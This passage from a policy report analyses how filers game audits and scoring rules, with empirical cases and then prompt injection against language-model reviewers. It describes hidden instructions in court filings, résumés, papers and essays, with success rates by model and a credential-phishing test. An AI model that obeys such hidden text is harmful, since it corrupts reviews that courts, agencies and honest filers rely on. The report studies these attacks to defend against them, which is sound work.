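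The audit rate needed to deter gaming also depends on how heavily a party weighs losses and how much it can lose. A sole trader who weighs a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain would comply at an audit rate of only 11 percent. A shell company with 15 in assets can't lose 40, so deterring it would take an audit rate of 40 percent, and raising the penalty would have no effect.

False accusations make the biggest difference. Suppose one in ten audits of a compliant filing wrongly finds a violation, and the regulator commits to the lowest audit rate that deters violations. Because compliant filers now risk a penalty too, that rate has to rise to nearly 22 percent. Of 100 honest filers, about two pay a penalty of 40 despite complying. Their combined loss is 87, more than the 65 that the regulator spends on audits. Commitment can still work. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership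 Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) allow for false alarms and conclude that an announced procedure leads the inspected side to comply under reasonable assumptions.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare peaks at the level of auditing that just deters gaming, and that auditing beyond that level lowers it. They also find that, to deter gaming, a decision-maker who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks.

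In the worked example, raising the penalty to 90 cuts the cost of audits from 65 to 33 and increases the loss to honest filers from 87 to 99. The total falls, so the planner and the regulator would both prefer the heavier penalty. But if a wrongful penalty of 90 caused more than about 109 in harm, for example by closing a small business, the planner would prefer the lighter penalty while the regulator would still prefer the heavier one.

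### Incentives inside each organisation

An agency's staff respond to whatever their superiors and the legislature measure, so the agency is not a single player with a payoff of 30 for each catch.

An agency that gets credit for recoveries but not for deterrence does better when everyone violates. In the starting case, if it commits to auditing just over 20 percent of filings, everyone complies, and it spends 60 per 100 filings and recovers nothing. If it audits just under 20 percent, everyone violates, and it catches almost 20 violations for a net return of about 540. Von Stengel's result on commitment excludes this case because it assumes that the regulator prefers compliance. With these payoffs, the agency prefers compliance only if it counts more than 6 of harm for every violation. Few officials would set out to encourage violations, but an agency that compares models by the tax they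 bring in per hour of audit work, as the IRS did in its pilot, gives a model no credit for the tax people pay because they fear an audit.

Rewarding catches can reduce violations when the agency can't commit to an audit rate. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) sets out the theory, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. Doubling the value of a catch to 60 would halve violations to 5 percent without changing the audit rate.

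Pressure for speed, by contrast, increases violations. If managers dislike the delay an audit causes as much as its direct cost, the audit's effective cost rises to 6 and violations double to 20 percent. If staff instead shorten their audits, and this cuts the cost by a third but halves the chance of detection, violations rise to about 13 percent while the agency's figures for cost and speed both improve.

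Large firms have an advantage in gaming because they can spread the cost of developing a method over more filings. Suppose a method costs 200 to develop and raises the average payoff from each filing that contains a violation by 5. A firm needs 40 such filings to break even. If the regulator responds by raising its audit rate for everyone, small firms that never gamed the review get more audits too. The regulator can avoid some of this unfairness by setting separate rates for large and small filers.

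Using one method on many filings can also work against the firm. With a 10 percent chance of detection on each filing, a firm that uses the method 40 times has a 98.5 percent chance of being caught at least once. If the regulator treats each filing separately, the firm pays a few penalties and keeps the rest of its gains. But if the regulator reopens all the related filings and finds every violation, the firm loses money on average by using the method on more than two filings. Reopening related filings after each discovery may therefore deter large filers more than a modest increase in the audit rate would.

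An adviser can make a method affordable for small filers too by selling it to many clients. At a fee of 3 per filing, the adviser recovers the 200 after 67 sales, and each client still expects to be 2 better off. The clients bear any penalties, and by then the adviser has already been paid. Each client may also judge the risk by its own filing alone, although an audit of any other client could expose the method and lead the regulator to all of them. The adviser knows how many clients use the method but has little reason to tell them. Unless the law penalises the adviser too, reopening the clients' filings punishes only the clients, and the adviser can go on to develop another method.

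## Have regulated parties adapted to scores and monitoring before?

The payoffs so far in this report are invented, but regulated parties have adapted to real scores and monitoring. Five well-known cases concern a poverty score in Colombia, tax monitoring in Spain, air pollution in the United States, Volkswagen's diesel cars, and the filings of US companies. In Colombia and Spain, people changed the record. In the two pollution cases, polluters changed their emissions while regulators were measuring them. The US companies changed the wording of their filings, and theirs is the only case that involved machine learning.

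### Changing the record

In the 1990s Colombia's government began using a household survey, the Census of the Poor, to decide who should get certain welfare benefits. Municipal staff went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling, income and family members. Software from the central government turned the answers into a score, from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the least poor. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers, so local politicians who wanted votes had access to the data.

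*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula for the eligibility score to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Before 1998, the records show no consistent jump at the cutoff of 47. From 1998, far more families scored at or just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

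To see what the scores should have looked like, Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. People answering those surveys had nothing to gain from a low score, and none of the surveys shows a sharp drop at 47. Camacho and Conover estimate from the gap between the two sets of data that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at roughly 7 percent of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

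The records also give some idea of who lowered the scores. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, so whoever lowered them had mostly changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. The same person entered all the data, and everyone had a score of 31 and identical schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, some 415,000 people belonged to families with suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

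The cliff was also larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before the next election. This fits politicians trading eligibility for votes. Families may also have cheated, since there were stories of people hiding their assets and even borrowing children for the interview.

A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, and municipalities may have become better at finding poor neighbourhoods. Either could have moved the whole distribution towards lower scores, but neither would produce a cliff at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover counted the more than 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula does not produce such a cliff by itself. The hardest explanation to rule out is that families and interviewers learned about the cutoff at around the same time as the officials. They may well have changed some of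 the three million scores. But a family that knew the cutoff without knowing the formula would have had trouble landing just below it.

Spanish firms knew less about how the authorities would judge them. In 1995 Spain's tax agency set up a unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below that line face the same taxes and submit the same information, and the same computer system checks their returns for inconsistencies. But the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified on average. A firm just above the line could avoid the unit by reporting slightly less revenue, without knowing how the auditors picked their cases.

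Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, looked at the accounts of Spanish firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusual number of them just below €6 million. To measure the effect, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms at each level of revenue, leaving out the region around the threshold. They then compared the actual number of firms in that region with the number the curve predicted. If *B* is the number of extra firms below the threshold, *n* is the number the curve predicts in each revenue band, and *w* is the width of a band, the average reduction in reported revenue is

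*b* = (*B* / *n*) × *w*

For example, if the curve predicted 100 firms in every €10,000 band and there were 940 extra firms below the threshold, the average reduction would be 9.4 × €10,000, or €94,000. (The counts are invented, but €94,000 is the real estimate.) This is about 1.6 percent of revenue, averaged over firms that reacted and firms that didn't. The firms that reacted cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000. The lower figure implies that about two-thirds of the firms with a reason to report revenue below the threshold stayed above it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute this to the cost of adjusting, since a firm that hides revenue may have to keep a second set of books or turn away customers who want to pay by card.

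The main rival explanation is that the firms really sold less, like Carla, who drove less to stay under the limit for vehicle costs. In that case, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue, materials and wages should both take up a larger share of revenue just above the threshold than just below it. The share spent on wages was higher above the threshold, but the share spent on materials was sharply lower. This suggests that firms below the threshold were overstating their purchases and understating their wages, both of which reduce tax. The comparison doesn't prove how much of the clustering came from false reporting, because the firms that chose to stay below the threshold may have differed from those above it in other ways. Some owners may also have split one business into two companies.

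The clustering was stronger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing, than among shops and restaurants. Business customers report their own purchases, so auditors can check a seller's claims against those reports. The reports deter cheating only if an auditor is likely to use them, and for firms that sell to businesses, moving into the special unit made that much more likely. An agency that holds third-party data but lacks the staff to use it gets only part of the benefit. Even when it does use the data, firms may move their false claims elsewhere, as firms in Ecuador did when they responded to better checks on their revenue by claiming higher costs.

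### Behaving well during the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter and more expensive controls, and the state can lose federal money for roads. For many years, a large share of the monitors ran only every sixth day, because this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA published the monitoring schedule in advance.

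Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution on the five days out of six when ground monitors were off. The satellite passes over every day and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites stayed flat across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth, when the monitors ran. It was on average 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days.

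Weather and the working week don't follow a six-day cycle, so a rival explanation would need something else that does. Zou tested for one in three ways. Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap. Neither did more than 800 sites that measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar but with no legal limit to exceed. When a six-day monitor shut down permanently, the gap around it closed, even though the calendar continued. It closed because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days, which suggests that people had been suppressing pollution on those days instead of moving it to the others.

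A gap of 1.6 percent can matter near a limit. If pollution at ground level moved in step with the satellite measure, a monitor average of 14.9 micrograms per cubic metre would mean a true average of about 15.1, above the annual limit of 15 at the time. The gap was also much larger when more was at stake. It exceeded 7 percent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when pollution had been far below the limit.

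It's less clear who was responsible. Zou doubts that factories organised this among themselves, since they seldom had ready access to the previous month's readings. Local governments did have the readings, and they would suffer if the county failed. They can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that local governments were 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in ten years of data. That can explain only a small part of the gap. Factories probably contributed too, because the gap was more often large in counties with many makers of wood products. Those plants usually run at about 60 percent of capacity, so they can move production between days more easily than a power station can.

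The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found a different pattern from Zou's. It estimates that from 2014 to 2020, pollution rose by about 9 percent when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, and by about 4 percent when daily monitors were off. Its result for six-day monitors was inconclusive. Zou had found a gap of less than 0.3 percent at three-day sites, too small to distinguish from zero.

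The inspectors used a much simpler method than Zou's. They did not control for weather or differences between sites, or exclude wildfires and other exceptional events. Their result for daily monitors is especially doubtful because these monitors are off when they break down or need maintenance, which doesn't happen at random. In the site-by-site comparison, 22 daily sites had significantly worse air while the monitor was off, and 24 while it was on. The evidence is stronger for sites with intermittent schedules, of which 151 had worse air while the monitor was off and only 17 while it was on. But neighbouring sites share the same air and often the same schedule, so the 151 results are not independent.

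The inspectors did not find malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the report's claims, but it didn't share those analyses with the inspectors. It still accepted both their recommendations. It stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 and promised that by the end of January 2026 it would have a tool to screen monitoring data for suspicious gaps.

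The EPA Office of Inspector General also reports that in 2017 Texas was sending a company readings from air monitors every five minutes. According to a national news organisation, the company allegedly used them to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less pollution. Oklahoma gave the company's plant in that state similar access, then withdrew it after hearing an allegation of this kind. If the allegations are true, the company didn't need to know when the monitor was running, because it could see the readings and adjust its emissions.

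Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. US regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. There, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation.

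Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models that met the limit in the laboratory exceeded it many times over on the road, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, then admitted that it had installed the software. It later said the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. Responsibility is clearer in this case than in the other four.

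Zou points out that in both pollution cases, emissions fell below their normal level only under observation. The instruments correctly measured air or exhaust that was cleaner at that moment. Better instruments would therefore not have helped, but measuring at times or places that the polluter could not tell were being monitored would have.

### Writing for machine readers

Publicly traded US companies file long reports with the SEC, which anyone can download. Over the past fifteen years, many of the readers have been computer programs. A common method is to count negative words. General dictionaries are bad for this because they classify words such as "liability" as negative, even though such words are often neutral in accounts. In 2011, finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a word list made for financial documents.

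In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that companies with more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for a program to process and reduced the negative tone that algorithms would measure. They estimated each company's machine readership from the number of automated downloads of its filings and the share of its stock held by investors with AI capabilities.

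Such companies might simply have had better news to report. In the 2020 working version of the paper, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) therefore distinguish between words that algorithms treat as negative and words that are negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers. Good news should reduce both kinds, but the companies specifically avoided the words that counted against them with algorithms. The publication of the 2011 list gives a second comparison, known as difference-in-differences. Suppose companies with many machine readers cut the listed words from 20 to 16 per thousand after 2011, while other companies cut them from 20 to 19. The first drop is 4 and the second is 1, so the estimated effect of machine readership is 3. (These counts are invented.)

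This design deals with the most obvious alternative explanations, but one remains. Companies with many machine readers also tend to have well-paid advisers, who might have adopted the new list sooner for other reasons, such as financial journalists starting to quote tone scores. In that case, the list would have changed the filings, but not because machines were reading them.

The 2023 article also considers the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that interprets words based on their context. Cao and colleagues report that this release further supports the link between machine readers and a less negative tone. Of the five cases, this comes closest to gaming a learned model. But BERT was public, so a company could run a draft through it before filing, which it cannot do with a regulator's private model.

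According to Cao's summary of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, the effect was stronger among companies that needed to raise money and among those with a low risk of lawsuits. This is consistent with companies weighing the benefit of a better tone against the risk of being accused of misleading investors.

The companies were writing mainly for investors. *When a machine is listening, CEOs talk differently* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes these readers as algorithmic traders and quantitative analysts, so the case is not evidence that companies tried to mislead the SEC. But the SEC receives the same documents, and wording chosen for trading algorithms could also unintentionally lower the score that a regulator's model gives the filing. Much of this rewording is probably lawful, since replacing a listed word with a neutral synonym may not change any of the facts.

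Companies may now be doing the same for newer language models. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some are drafting filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, but it doesn't name any of them. Its main support is a class exercise by Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago. His students try to get a more favourable response from a model by reordering a company's disclosure without rewriting its content, which can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

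The exercise shows that the method can work on some models, but it doesn't show that companies use it. It does make the claim more plausible, because reordering a document takes little effort and is hard to prosecute when all the required facts are there. Levy thinks the SEC should pay more attention to how managers might bias statements that investors read through AI.

### What carries over to a hidden model

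| Case | Who adapted | What they knew | What changed | Size of the effect | Type of rule or reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Probably local officials, perhaps some families | The formula and the cutoff | Recorded answers | About 3 million people's scores | Fixed formula |
| Spain | Firms | The revenue threshold | Mostly reported figures, perhaps some real sales | €94,000 per firm on average | Fixed threshold |
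| US air pollution | Probably local governments and some factories | The monitoring calendar | Emissions on monitored days | 1.6 percent on average, over 7 percent near the limit | Fixed calendar |
| Volkswagen | The company | The test procedure | Emissions during tests | Up to 40 times the limit on the road | Fixed test |
| US company filings | Companies with many machine readers | A public word list, later a public model | Wording | Less negative tone | Word counts, later learned models |

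None of the five cases involved a regulator's AI model. In each case, the parties knew the cutoff, date or list of words that mattered most. A filer facing a hidden model has no such information, so the sizes in the table are not reliable forecasts for AI review.

In Colombia, hiding the formula seems to have prevented people from aiming precisely at the cutoff, but not from shifting their scores in their favor. The same officials worked both with and without the formula. Before they had it, the number of families did not drop sharply at a score of 47, but officials were already using the survey to win votes. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before elections, especially in 1997. When the government introduced a new survey in 2003, it changed the questions and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover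 nevertheless cite research that documents manipulation by individuals under the new system. Even without the formula, a family can guess that its possessions will count against it.

The same is probably true of a learned model. A plumber can guess that a very large claim for vehicle costs looks suspicious, but not how the model weighs it against the rest of the return. Filers may work out more from experience, and researchers have tested this with simulated firms that learn a rule from repeated reviews.

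Hiding the cutoff also makes gaming harder to detect. The Colombian and Spanish cases were discovered because so many people aimed at the same number. If every plumber believes that the limit for vehicle costs is $15,000, false claims will pile up just below it, where an analyst can see them on a chart. But if their guesses are spread between $12,000 and $18,000, the same amount of false reporting will leave no visible pile. So when filers don't know where the cutoff is, a smooth distribution is weak evidence that they are honest.

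Comparison with independent data doesn't have this weakness. The household surveys in Colombia, the satellite over the monitoring sites and the instruments on the Volkswagens all measured something that the parties had no reason or no means to manipulate. A tax agency can make the same kind of comparison with bank records or random audits, whatever model it uses and however much filers know about the model. The Spanish estimate is weaker because its benchmark is a curve based on the assumption that the number of firms would otherwise have changed smoothly with revenue.

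Adaptation was strongest in counties close to the pollution limit, in towns with close elections and in companies that needed to raise money. This suggests looking at such groups separately, because an agency that checked only the average effect could easily miss the adaptation. But many parties did not adapt even when the rule was public and the benefit was clear, such as the two-thirds of Spanish firms that stayed above the threshold. The inspection game assumes that filers will take any gain, so it probably overstates how many of them will game a review.

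We can't estimate how common gaming is from these cases. Researchers chose them because there was a published threshold to examine or an independent measurement for comparison, and successful gaming may have gone undetected where neither existed.

Secrecy has another limit. The EPA stopped publishing its calendar, but state and local agencies still receive it because their technicians have to visit the monitors and collect the filters. Those agencies are part of the governments that Zou suspects of timing their warnings to the schedule. He had already considered a random schedule drawn up at the start of each year, but doubted it would stay hidden from local polluters.

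## What happens when a language model reads the filing?

The companies that avoided negative words were choosing language that investors would read too. When a language model reads the filing, a filer can also try prompt injection, which means writing a sentence addressed to the model in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. The model may do so because it receives both its instructions and the documents it assesses as text.

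Suppose the tax agency asks people to explain large deductions by letter, including David, the plumber who claimed $9,900 in false vehicle costs. The agency has told its language model to summarise each letter and list anything an examiner should check. Software extracts the text from David's file and adds it to the agency's instructions. The model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. If a sentence in David's letter reads like an instruction, it can shape the answer just as the agency's instructions do.

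Developers try to prevent this by marking which part of the text comes from the operator and training models to give it priority. But training only makes a model more likely to respect the markers, and it can still fail to do so. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) says that nothing in a language model's design reliably makes it treat outside text purely as data.

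The agency's scoring formula doesn't have this weakness. The line for vehicle costs holds an amount, and the formula can only calculate with it. With the formula, David chooses the input *x*, but the agency chooses the function *s* that turns it into a score. With a language model, text in *x* can change the task the model performs, so David also gains some influence over *s*.

Persuasive writing and false figures don't give David that influence. If he wrote a moving letter about the long drives to his rural customers, the model might give it too much weight, but it would still be doing the agency's task, and an examiner could read the same argument and reject it. If he invented a mileage figure, the model might summarise the letter faithfully, and an auditor could find the error by asking for the mileage log. An injected instruction makes no claim about vehicle costs, so it contains nothing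 for an auditor to check. It could work in a letter where every figure is true, and the resulting summary may look as accurate as any other.

Prompt injection also takes less knowledge than most gaming. David only has to guess that a language model will read his letter. He would probably want to hide the instruction from people, and most known attempts do this with text that software can extract but a reader can't see. Hidden text may contain only extra keywords and no instruction, and including such cases makes a large difference to any count of prompt injection attempts.

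### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The best-documented attempt in the United States took place in a court. Matthew Elliott, representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for a default judgment in Connecticut Superior Court. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's later decision, which found that the motion contained text that people could not see but software could extract. The hidden text was an instruction to any AI system reviewing the motion to side with Elliott and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error that needed correcting.

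Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper and found the hidden text. He warned Elliott about concealing text and ordered him to explain himself. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing, but these were jokes rather than instructions to an AI.

Elliott told the court that he had been auditing its use of AI. In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find his instruction, or an AI would process it and so reveal that the court was using one. This leaves out a third outcome, in which the AI follows the instruction and nobody notices. His explanation also doesn't fit the instruction, which asked for a result in his favour when a test could have asked for a harmless sign in the output. The judge did not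 find the explanation credible.

On 6 August the judge withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott must now file on paper, in person, but his lawsuit can continue. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the restriction as a way to prevent further injections while preserving his access to the court. Elliott objected that the court scans paper filings, so hidden text could still end up in an electronic file.

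The court did not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had no effect on any ruling. The judge still punished the attempt, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He did use AI for other work, including translating a Brazilian ruling on prompt injection that he cited in his decision.

Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in June 2026, but it only requires people to verify what their AI tools produce, such as legal citations. It doesn't cover someone who tries to corrupt the output of another person's tool. The judge therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side could not see or answer. Lee and Wood (2026) argue in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* that most AI policies have the same gap. Regulators have another problem, because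 a tax return has no opposing party who might notice the text.

404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. Its decision went against Elliott, and when asked about prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the instruction would have failed on a court that did use AI, because it was a single test, the motion might have failed anyway, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. A proper test would compare results for the same document with and without the instruction.

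### Courts that do use AI

Brazilian labour courts use AI on filings, and at least two of the courts have found instructions hidden in a filing. In May 2026 a court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers over one such case. The fine was 10 percent of the amount in dispute, or about US$16,000. According to Lee and Wood, the court's AI system, Galileu, flagged the hidden text and blocked it before the model processed it.

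The lawyers may not have been aiming at the court. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes the text as directed at the court's AI, but Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) reports that it was written to make any AI tool used in the case prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. The employer's lawyers would be the ones preparing a defence, so they may have been the target. An article by OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, adds that the court decided the case by default, meaning the employer had not put up a defence.

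The target is clearer in an appeal from Salvador, also dated May 2026, which contained a hidden command to grant all its requests. According to the ruling, published by the legal news site Migalhas, the court's IT department confirmed both the command and an attempt to manipulate the court's decision-support system. This is the closest confirmed case to an attack on a regulator's review model, because the target was a public body's own system. The department's finding doesn't establish that the hidden text changed any output.

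Other Brazilian authorities have started to respond. Rondônia's bar association suspended a lawyer while it investigated a similar allegation, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). A technical note by CIJMG (2026), which advises judges in Minas Gerais, treats hidden instructions as deliberate procedural fraud.

### How often people try it

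Court cases come to light one at a time, so they can't show how common prompt injection is. The best estimate comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés, dated July 2019 to December 2025, from the recruitment software company hireEZ. A program looked for text that software could extract but a person could not see, and a language model then judged whether someone had hidden it to manipulate the screening. Together they flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent.

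Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because their detector may have missed some hidden text. But their manual checks suggest that only about 86 percent of the flagged résumés contained a manipulation attempt, which would reduce the total to around 1,750, or 0.9 percent. They also checked 100 résumés that two different detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, the detectors could still have missed hidden text in as many as 3 percent of cleared résumés. The true rate could therefore be slightly below 1 percent or several times higher.

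In more than 90 percent of the flagged résumés, applicants had hidden only material such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement, not instructions. The shares in the study imply that about 140 résumés, or roughly 1 in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. The university's own article, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), instead reports that at least 1 percent contained hidden instructions.

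Hidden keywords are closer to David's false mileage figure than to prompt injection in the strict sense, because they give the model misleading material but leave its task unchanged. They can also work on older software that just counts matching words, which may be why they were already in use in 2019. Zhang and colleagues suggest they are also popular because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, a step that may discard a hidden instruction but keep a hidden keyword that names a skill. A regulator that extracts a few facts from each filing before scoring it might see the same pattern.

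The share of résumés with hidden text has changed less than some accounts suggest. In the longer of the study's two datasets, it was 0.6 to 0.8 percent from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. Kingery reports a sevenfold rise in the number of such résumés between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share fell from around 1.5 percent to 1 percent over the same period, so the rise came from a growing volume of applications. Both figures matter to an agency, because the share indicates how common the behaviour is and the number determines how much work it creates.

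Explicit instructions may be becoming more common among flagged résumés. They appeared in 9.5 percent of those in the newer dataset (about 94 résumés), compared with 4.3 percent (about 45) in the one that goes back to 2019. The counts are small and the datasets come from different products, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The study did not test whether any of the hidden text improved an applicant's chances. Some applicants may not have known it was there, since they could have used a template that already contained it. Hidden text could also be much less common among regulatory filers, because a firm that deceives a regulator may face a penalty, while a job applicant who gets caught will probably lose only that job opportunity.

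### How often it works

Experiments with scientific papers show the effect more clearly. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, and some of them now use language models to help. In 2025 *Nature* reported that authors had hidden instructions to these models in their manuscripts. Two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, have since written rules on the subject. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 classifies hidden instructions by authors as research misconduct. ICML 2026 has two policies for reviewers and permits them to use language models that meet its privacy requirements.

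Li and colleagues tested 12 language models on 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once in its original form and once with a hidden instruction asking for a favourable review. The added text looked like an ordinary notice to a human reader. The results below cover only papers that the same model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, because those scores had the most room to rise. Each range shows the lowest and highest result across the three conferences.

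| Model | Papers whose score rose | Papers that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI, 2024) | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 12–59% | 12–58% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google, 2025) | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba, 2026) | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, 2026) | 7–13% | 0–5% |

The choice of model matters, but a newer model isn't always safer. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as the older Gemini models, while Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted well despite being older and fairly small. Results for a single model also varied with the papers. The instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's scores for 96 percent of the low-scoring NeurIPS papers but only 26 percent of those from ICLR 2025. An agency therefore can't rely on tests run on someone else's documents.

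The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are encouraging, but they cover only one instruction. When Li and colleagues varied the instruction for Gemini-3-Flash, its wording mattered most. The strongest version worked on nearly every paper, while weaker versions had much less effect. Placing the instruction elsewhere in the paper could raise the success rate to 91 percent, but repeating it did not consistently help. A determined filer could try many versions, so resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the best one.

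The benchmark may also overstate part of the effect. Li and colleagues found that the hidden instruction often reduced the number of criticisms in a review, but this happened in about 30 to 38 percent of cases even for the GPT-5 models, whose scores barely changed. A language model can produce a different review after a trivial change to its input, so some reviews would probably have contained fewer criticisms even without the hidden instruction. The experiment did not include a third set of papers with a harmless sentence added, which would have shown how many.

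Some models gave weak papers high scores even without a hidden instruction. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, gave more than 90 percent of the untampered papers a score of at least 8. In two of the conferences, the hidden instruction raised the score of every paper that had scored below 8, but there were only about 20 such papers in one and 10 in the other. A regulator using such a model would miss many deficient filings even if every filer were honest.

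In an experiment with school essays that used a more detailed scoring system, adding a sentence that demanded the top mark had a large effect on the scores. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, took a random sample of 100 essays from a trial exam for Estonian ninth-graders. GPT-4.1 graded each essay on nine criteria, such as argument and punctuation, for up to 3 points each and 27 in total. The researchers then added the sentence and had the model grade the essays again.

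Every essay gained at least 2 points. The average gain was 6.43 and the largest was 16. In the full set of ninth-grade essays, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the average of two human graders by 2.94 points on average, so the average gain from the injection was more than twice the model's ordinary error. Without the injection, GPT-4.1 gave these essays an average of nearly 18 points. That left room for an increase of about 9 points before the maximum score, and the injection achieved roughly 70 percent of it. Worse essays had more room to gain, so in regulatory review an injection would most help the filers with the most serious problems to hide.

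Grading each criterion separately did not protect the model, because it received the whole essay, including the injected sentence, all nine times. The grading prompt put the essay in quotation marks but didn't tell the model to ignore instructions inside them. Karjus and colleagues recommend adding that rule and keeping a person involved, though they tested neither. They say the experiment was not a systematic analysis. It used one model and one injected sentence, and it shows what can happen to an unprotected system, not what would happen to a carefully built one.

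Neither experiment tested a defence, so their results can't show how often an injection would succeed against an agency that separates documents from instructions and checks files for hidden text.

The damage also depends on what the model can do with its output. Lee and Wood describe a December 2025 test of Vincent, an AI assistant for legal research. Security researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document, and when Vincent processed it, a fake login page appeared that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw. A regulator's model with access to confidential files or other software could do more harm than one that only writes summaries.

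### Is anyone doing this to regulators?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of prompt injection against a review model used by a tax, securities, patent, procurement or grant agency. Bush and Gray argue that patent applicants have especially strong incentives to try it, but don't name anyone who has.

Attempts might be rare because few regulators have used language models on filings for long, many filings consist mainly of numbers in fixed fields, and the penalties can be severe. The patent office, for example, can strike a document, end the proceeding and refer the responsible person for discipline. The applicant could also lose the patent in court, but only if there is clear and convincing evidence that the deception was intentional and affected the outcome.

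Injected instructions are also unlikely to work on some systems. Bush and Gray point out that patent examiners use an AI tool to search for similar documents. Such a tool ranks documents by how closely they match, so hidden words might change the ranking, but the tool has no written instructions for them to override. The risk would be greater if an examiner asked a language model to summarise the application or compare it with earlier patents.

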